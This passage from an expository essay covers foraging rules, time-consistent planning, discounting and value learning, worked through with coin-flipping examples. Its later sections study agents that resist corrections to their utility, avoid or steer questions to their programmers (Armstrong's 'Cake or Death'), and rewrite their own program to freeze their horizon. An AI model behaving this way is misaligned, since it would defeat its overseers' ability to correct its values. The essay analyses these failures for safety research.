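The rule depends on a supply of fresh coins. With only two coins and 40 steps, leaving A after nine flips yields 1.98 nats, compared with 2.04 for flipping each coin fifteen times. The loss is small, but the agent leaves A too early because the rule is built for cases where another fresh coin follows B.

In a world with finitely many sources, the gains from each source shrink toward zero, so the long-run average gain per step is zero whatever the agent does. The rule can't choose between plans because they all have the same average. This applies to Little and Sommer's maze, which has 144 transition distributions.

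A threshold that falls as the sources run down can partly replace the constant average. Moskovitz and colleagues used such a threshold to compare their agents with the theorem in simple tasks with three different distances between rewards. On average, the agents left at about the time this version of the theorem predicts when γ = 1, and close to the time a discounted version predicts when γ = 0.99. The agents could use γ = 1 because a λ below 1 keeps the total reward finite even without discounting.

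A forager can handle patches that differ if it knows how they differ. Suppose every second coin in the endless row has either two heads or two tails, so that the first flip yields 0.693 nats and later flips yield nothing. The agent should flip these coins once and the uniform coins eight times, for an average of 0.050 nats per step. It applies the same threshold to both kinds of coin.

The theorem doesn't tell the forager where to go next. In *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil list among the theorem's limitations that it doesn't explicitly model how resources are distributed in space. In a row of coins there is only one way to go, but an agent in a maze has to choose a route, and the value of each room depends on what lies beyond it. The maze also lacks a clear division between patches and travel. Every move shows the agent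 where an action leads, so it keeps gaining information as it walks through unfamiliar rooms.

The rule can fail badly when the forager has to find out whether a patch is good. In 1977 Oaten proposed a stochastic alternative to Charnov's model. In Oaten's model, foragers use what they have found so far to decide how long to stay. In some later models of this type, good and bad patches look alike, so a predator can tell them apart only by its success in finding prey.

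Suppose one patch in ten holds ten items of food, which the forager finds at one per step, and the other patches are empty. Travel between patches takes two steps. A good strategy is to search each patch for one step and stay only if there is food. On average, a visit then yields one item and takes 3.9 steps including travel, for a rate of 0.26 items per step. A forager that searched every patch for ten steps would average only 0.08 items per step.

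Yet the expected gain from the first step in a new patch is 0.1 items, well below the average of 0.26. By Charnov's rule, a forager that knew this average would skip every patch. The first step is worth taking because it shows whether nine more items will follow. The forager should consider whole plans for the rest of its visit, and stay if any of them has a higher expected gain per expected step than the average. On arrival, the plan "search once and stay only if there is food" has an expected gain of one item in an expected 1.9 steps, or 0.53 per step. After an unsuccessful search, every plan has an expected gain of zero, so the forager should leave.

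To compare such plans, the forager has to predict what it will believe after each possible result, which is belief-state planning within a single patch. An agent that seeks only information faces the same problem when its early observations are uninformative by themselves. For example, an agent that wants to know whether an odd number of ten switches are up would leave before looking at any of them if it followed Charnov's rule.

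## Will the agent keep to its plan as its utility changes?

A plan is of little use if the agent will abandon it later. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still chooses what it planned in every situation the plan covered. Falling information gains don't have to make an agent inconsistent, because it can foresee the fall. An agent becomes inconsistent when it forecasts its gains wrongly, or when the way it weights the future shifts as time passes.

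### Changing course without changing the plan

A plan here gives an action for every possible history, not one fixed sequence of actions. In the ten-step corridor, for example, the belief-state planner decides in advance to leave coin A after thirteen, fourteen or fifteen flips, depending on how they land. However they land, the agent does what it had planned for that case.

Sun and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lifespan never has conflicting aims at different times. Information gains add up in expectation, so an agent that maximises its remaining expected gain also maximises the expected gain over its whole life, even though each flip changes the score of the next. For instance, after one flip of the uniform coin, flipping the coin that lands heads either 77% or 23% of the time has an expected gain 0.017 nats higher than flipping the uniform coin again, whether the agent counts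 from now or from its original prior.

The fixed-reward planner, by contrast, does not keep to its plan. When it starts at coin A, it plans to flip A for ever, but it leaves after two flips however they land, so an unexpected result can't explain the change. At coin B it again plans to stay for ever, and it would break that plan too if it could turn back.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That describes the fixed-reward planner well, because its errors about what it will gain lead it to mispredict what it will do.

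### Ignoring the conflict, binding oneself, or planning around it

Economists have studied agents that forecast correctly and still abandon their plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considers a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period and can revise his plan at any time. Strotz asks whether the consumer will follow his original plan even if everything turns out as he expected.

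Whether a consumer keeps to his plan depends on why he weights some dates more than others. In Strotz's example, he may value a glass of champagne on 26 September highly because that day is his birthday or because the day is close. The birthday adds the same weight however far away it is, but closeness adds more as the date approaches.

A consumer has 11 units of food for three days, and his utility from each day is the logarithm of what he eats that day. He gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 1/2 and the day after 1/3. His best plan is to eat 6, 3 and 2 units, because the weight divided by the amount is then 1/6 on every day. On the second day he has 5 units left, but he now gives that day a weight of 1 and the third day 1/2. He therefore eats 3.33 units instead of the planned 3 and leaves 1.67 for the last day.

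Strotz describes three responses. A consumer who doesn't notice the conflict keeps making plans and breaking them, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. One who notices it can bind himself in advance, or he can choose the best plan among those he will follow.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which each response leads to a different result. An agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again at step 2. At step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At the start, the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. When it reaches step 2, it gives that step a weight of 3 and step 3 a weight of 1.

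| Plan | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the remaining rewards at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 now | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that ignores the conflict continues, expecting a value of 9, but changes its mind at step 2 and ends up with 5. An agent that can bind itself at step 1 to wait gets the 9. An agent that can't bind itself but foresees its choice at step 2 takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8. Binding is therefore worth up to 1 unit to the agent that foresees its choice.

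Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. He thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often, since they will give something up to keep their options open. An exploring agent has the same reason for caution, because the best action at step 20 depends on what it learns in the first 19. If it binds itself, it should be to a rule that responds to outcomes rather than to a fixed list of actions.

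An agent can look for the best plan it will follow by treating itself at each future step as a separate player in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove, under mild conditions on the rewards and weights, that there is at least one policy that no player would gain by abandoning alone. There may be several such policies with different values, which they see as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

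### Which discount weights are consistent

Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, some constant $\alpha_k$ satisfies

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k$$

The weights may all shrink or grow together, but their proportions must stay the same.

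The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive constant can't change which plan scores highest. It is also necessary, because whenever the proportions change, some pair of rewards produces a reversal. For example, an agent might first give two future dates weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and later give them weights of 1 and 0.7. If it can choose a reward of 1 on the earlier date or 1.3 on the later one, it first prefers to wait, by 0.52 to 0.5, but later prefers the earlier reward, by 1 to 0.91.

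This condition allows more than Koopmans's axiom does. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are consistent if they belong permanently to steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. A fixed lifetime, which gives every step up to the last a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0, is also consistent. But if the weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting is consistent, as Strotz showed in 1955. In his terms, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

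Hyperbolic weights fail this test. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. If a reward $t$ days away has the weight $1/(1+0.4t)$, the distant \$110 is worth 8.21 and the distant \$100 is worth 7.69, so the agent prefers the \$110. With no delay, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 only 78.6. The agent switches to the \$100 when it is seven days away. With exponential discounting, the agent would compare 100 with 110γ at every distance, so it would never switch.

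A horizon that moves forward with the agent can lead to worse results. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect only one reward, at a step of its choosing, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next. At step 1 it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. For the same reason, it waits at every later step and never collects a reward. An agent that discounts exponentially, by a factor of 0.95 per step, would plan to collect 4/5 at step 4 and then do so.

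If the agent with the moving horizon knew that it would keep postponing, it could do better. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two policies that the agent would not abandon at any step. One collects the reward at any odd step, and the other at any even step. At step 1, the agent can wait if it expects to collect the reward at step 2. If it expects to wait again at step 2, waiting brings no reward within its horizon, so it takes the reward of 1/2 at step 1.

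### Putting off the walk to coin B

The same weights affect an agent that forecasts its information gains correctly. In the next table, the agent starts at coin A, and a ten-step corridor leads to coin B. The figures are calculations from the coins' average gains, not experimental results.

| How the agent plans | Flips of A in its first plan | Flips of A before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gains, fixed lifetime of 40 steps | 15 | 15 |
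| Correct gains, exponential weights (γ = 0.95) | 15 | 15 |
| Correct gains, always the next 40 steps | 15 | about 30 |
| Correct gains, hyperbolic weights $1/(1+0.4t)$ | about 20 | about 44 |
| Fixed gains, exponential weights (γ = 0.95) | unlimited | 2 |

An agent that always plans 40 steps ahead first intends to flip each coin fifteen times. After fifteen flips of A, its horizon has moved fifteen steps later, so it would have time for thirty flips of B if it left now. The thirtieth would be worth only 0.016 nats, while one more flip of A is worth 0.028, so the agent stays. It leaves only when A's next flip is worth no more than B's thirtieth. If it leaves after thirty flips, it reaches B at step 40, when its first plan would have ended. By then it has gained 1.33 nats, compared with the 2.04 it had planned and the 1.46 it would have gained by staying at A for all 40 steps.

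The agent with hyperbolic weights postpones the walk in a similar way. After the twenty flips it planned, it wants about five more, because the next flip of A now has five times the weight of a flip of B ten steps later, up from 1.4 times in the first plan.

Small inconsistencies need not cause a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss, as judged by the agent's initial weights, that depends on how far the weights shift between consecutive steps and between the first and last steps. If we apply their result to exponential weights that stop after $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is $2\gamma^H$ times the most the agent could have earned. With γ = 0.95 and a horizon of 100 steps, the loss is at most about 1.2%. For the eleven-step horizon that Little and Sommer used, the limit is 114%, which doesn't rule out a total loss. Their agents explored well in practice,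 but their planner has no guarantee against putting off a long journey.

### Keeping to a bad plan

The fixed-reward planner's discount weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency, but that condition covers only the weights. The planner still reverses its plan because it replaces its reward table after every flip.

We could force the planner to be consistent by binding it to its first plan. It would then flip A forever and gain 1.46 nats in 40 steps, compared with 1.63 when it is free to break its plan. Binding does raise the discounted total, from 0.85 to 0.98, but a planner with correct forecasts would get 1.10, because binding doesn't correct the forecast that caused the reversal.

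An agent can also plan consistently from wrong beliefs. For example, an agent may be certain that every coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, when the coin it is flipping lands heads 60% of the time. As it flips the coin, it becomes almost sure that the rate is 80% and expects to learn almost nothing more. Each of its choices agrees with its earlier plan, but its estimated gains are wrong throughout.

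Consistency therefore can't replace the forecasts needed to solve Little and Sommer's problem. Belief-state planning provides both consistency and forecasts, but the gains it predicts are accurate only if its prior and model are.

### Learning what one likes

The coin-flipping agent knows what it wants, which is an accurate estimate. An agent may also be unsure of its own preferences and learn about them as it acts. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops a theory of such agents that Cyert and DeGroot had introduced. The agent has several possible utility functions, one for each possible "state of mind" $\theta$, and a probability for each. Its adaptive utility for an outcome $r$ is the average

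$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,[u(r \mid \theta)]$$

Houlding's running example is a shopper who has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her and a banana is worth either 1 or 0 with equal probability. If she is buying lunch for one day, she should choose the apple, since the banana is worth 0.5 on average. If she is buying lunch on each of two days, choosing apples both times gives 1.2. Trying the banana first gives 0.5 on average, and on the second day she can choose the fruit she prefers, which is worth 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. The total is 1.3, so she should try the banana first.

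Her valuation of bananas will change after one bite, but her plan already covers what to buy whether or not she likes them. She is dynamically consistent because she maximises the same expected total throughout, averaged over everything she might turn out to like. The belief-state planner is consistent for the same reason, since its scores change with what it learns but its objective stays fixed.

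Unlike information gains, the utilities of a banana-lover and a banana-hater have no natural common scale to average them on. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but if we did this to the banana-lover's utilities, the shopper would choose the banana even for a single lunch. Boutilier solved this by assuming that all the possible utility functions share the same best and worst outcomes. Houlding shows how to put the functions on a common scale without that assumption, but the agent still has to be able to compare outcomes across states of mind.

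Some evidence suggests that people plan for what they will learn about their tastes. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which buyers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them described the purchases slightly better than one in which buyers always choose the brand that looks best at the moment.

Houlding also reviews Witsenhausen's theory of "assumed permanence", which works like the fixed-reward approximation. The decision maker assumes that her current preferences will last, chooses accordingly, and re-evaluates them at the next decision. She needs no model of how her preferences will change, but she may make early commitments that are hard to reverse. A shopper who assumes permanence would never try the banana, because at 0.5 it always looks worse than the apple.

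### Averaging over possible utilities

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, applied a similar idea to artificial agents whose designers can't write down the right utility function. As LessWrong's *value learning* explains, Dewey's agent considers a whole pool of utility functions and weights them by their probability. Those probabilities depend on the agent's interaction history, meaning everything it has done and observed. If $h$ is a complete history, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

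$$\sum_h p(h \mid a) \sum_U p(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

*Value learners & wireheading* points out that the inner sum is itself a utility function, because it depends only on the history. The agent therefore has one fixed objective, even though its beliefs about which $U$ is right keep changing. Adding beliefs to the state made information gain stationary in much the same way.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the calculation with a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich but doesn't know whether the owner is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out the location subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges its future by its current mixture of utilities, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5 whatever it learns first, so finding out seems only to lose 0.1. If it judges each future by the utility it would hold after seeing the evidence, finding out leads to a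 correct delivery and is worth 0.9.

Skalse and Shovelain, in *Updating Utility Functions*, describe the general choice facing an agent that now has utility $U_1$ and is considering a plan with outcome $O$, in which it would have utility $U_2$. If it scores the plan by $U_1(O)$, it has a reason to resist any change to its utility, even a correction. If it scores the plan by $U_2(O)$ and can influence $U_2$, it has a reason to adopt a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Dewey's agent avoids both problems as long as it can't influence the probabilities $p(U \mid h)$ in a direction it can predict.

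### When an agent steers its own learning

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how an agent with that influence can go wrong. In its "Cake or Death" example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

| How the agent judges asking | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
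|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally likely, scored by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both answers equally likely, scored by its later values | 2 | 1.5 |
| Answer certain to be "cake", scored by its later values | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5 at half a unit each. If it asks and follows the answer, it will produce either one cake or three deaths. Using its present values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. If it instead uses the values it will have after hearing the answer, they are worth 1 and 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

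In the last case, the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes, and it can bake just one. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and three deaths still score 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would go to great lengths to hear "cake".

An agent that learns about facts by Bayes' rule can't manipulate its learning this way. If it is sure the evidence will confirm something, it must already believe it. Before a coin flip, the average of the agent's possible next beliefs equals its current belief, so it can choose how much to learn but not what to conclude. Armstrong requires the same for values and calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics". For every action the agent considers, the expected future probability that a given utility is correct must equal the current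 probability.

An agent can meet even this requirement and still prefer not to ask. Suppose it can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It expects to be told that the moral option is the hard one. By symmetry, the expected probability of "cake" stays at one half, so the agent meets the requirement. Yet hearing the answer lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact, including which option is easy. He acknowledges that it isn't clear how to design such an agent.

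His alternative is to compensate the agent for each change. When its utility switches from $u$ to $v$, the agent's new utility is $v$, minus the amount of $v$ it expects to achieve, plus the amount of $u$ it would have expected without the switch. If it expected 5 units of $u$ before and expects 8 units of $v$ afterwards, its total after the switch is 8 − 8 + 5 = 5, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. However, like Witsenhausen's decision maker, the agent plans as if its present utility would last, and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

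### Aiming at the limit of a sequence

Skalse and Shovelain propose another way to give an agent a fixed objective while its understanding of that objective improves. Its designers define a process that would produce a sequence of utility functions $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$, each a refinement of the one before. If the sequence converges, the agent maximises the limit:

$$U_\infty = \lim_{i \to \infty} U_i$$

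In one possible process, simulated human brains would spend years working out what people want, then pass their best guess and their notes to a new group. The agent would treat $U_\infty$ as an unknown quantity and gather evidence about it, as the coin-flipping agent does with $\theta$, without having to run the process. Skalse and Shovelain expect it would also keep its options open while unsure, and resist changes that pointed it away from the limit.

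The designers would have to ensure that the limit exists and is the one they want. If $U_1, U_2, U_3, \ldots$ score an outcome at $1/2, 3/4, 7/8, \ldots$, the limit is 1. If the scores alternate between 0 and 1 forever, there is no limit, and the agent has nothing to maximise. Even when a limit exists, the first thousand terms don't constrain it unless the agent also knows how fast the sequence converges.

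Skalse and Shovelain note that their method is unwieldy and wouldn't work as it stands with current reinforcement learning agents. The process might also need information that nobody has yet collected. If the process can request a survey, for instance, the agent might influence the results and so change $U_\infty$, which brings back the manipulation Armstrong describes.

Approximation causes a further problem for agents that learn what to value. Scoring every complete history is impossible in practice, so a real agent might look only $N$ steps ahead. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent would want to change its own program so that it looked $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, and so on, because it would currently see any update that takes a later date into account as unwanted drift in its values.

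The agent that always plans 40 steps ahead for its two coins would have the same incentive. If it could rewrite its program at the start, it would fix its horizon at step 40 and gain the 2.04 nats it planned instead of 1.33. That change would suit someone who wanted 40 steps of information, but someone who wanted the agent to keep exploring would see it as sabotage, because after step 40 the agent would have no reason to do anything.
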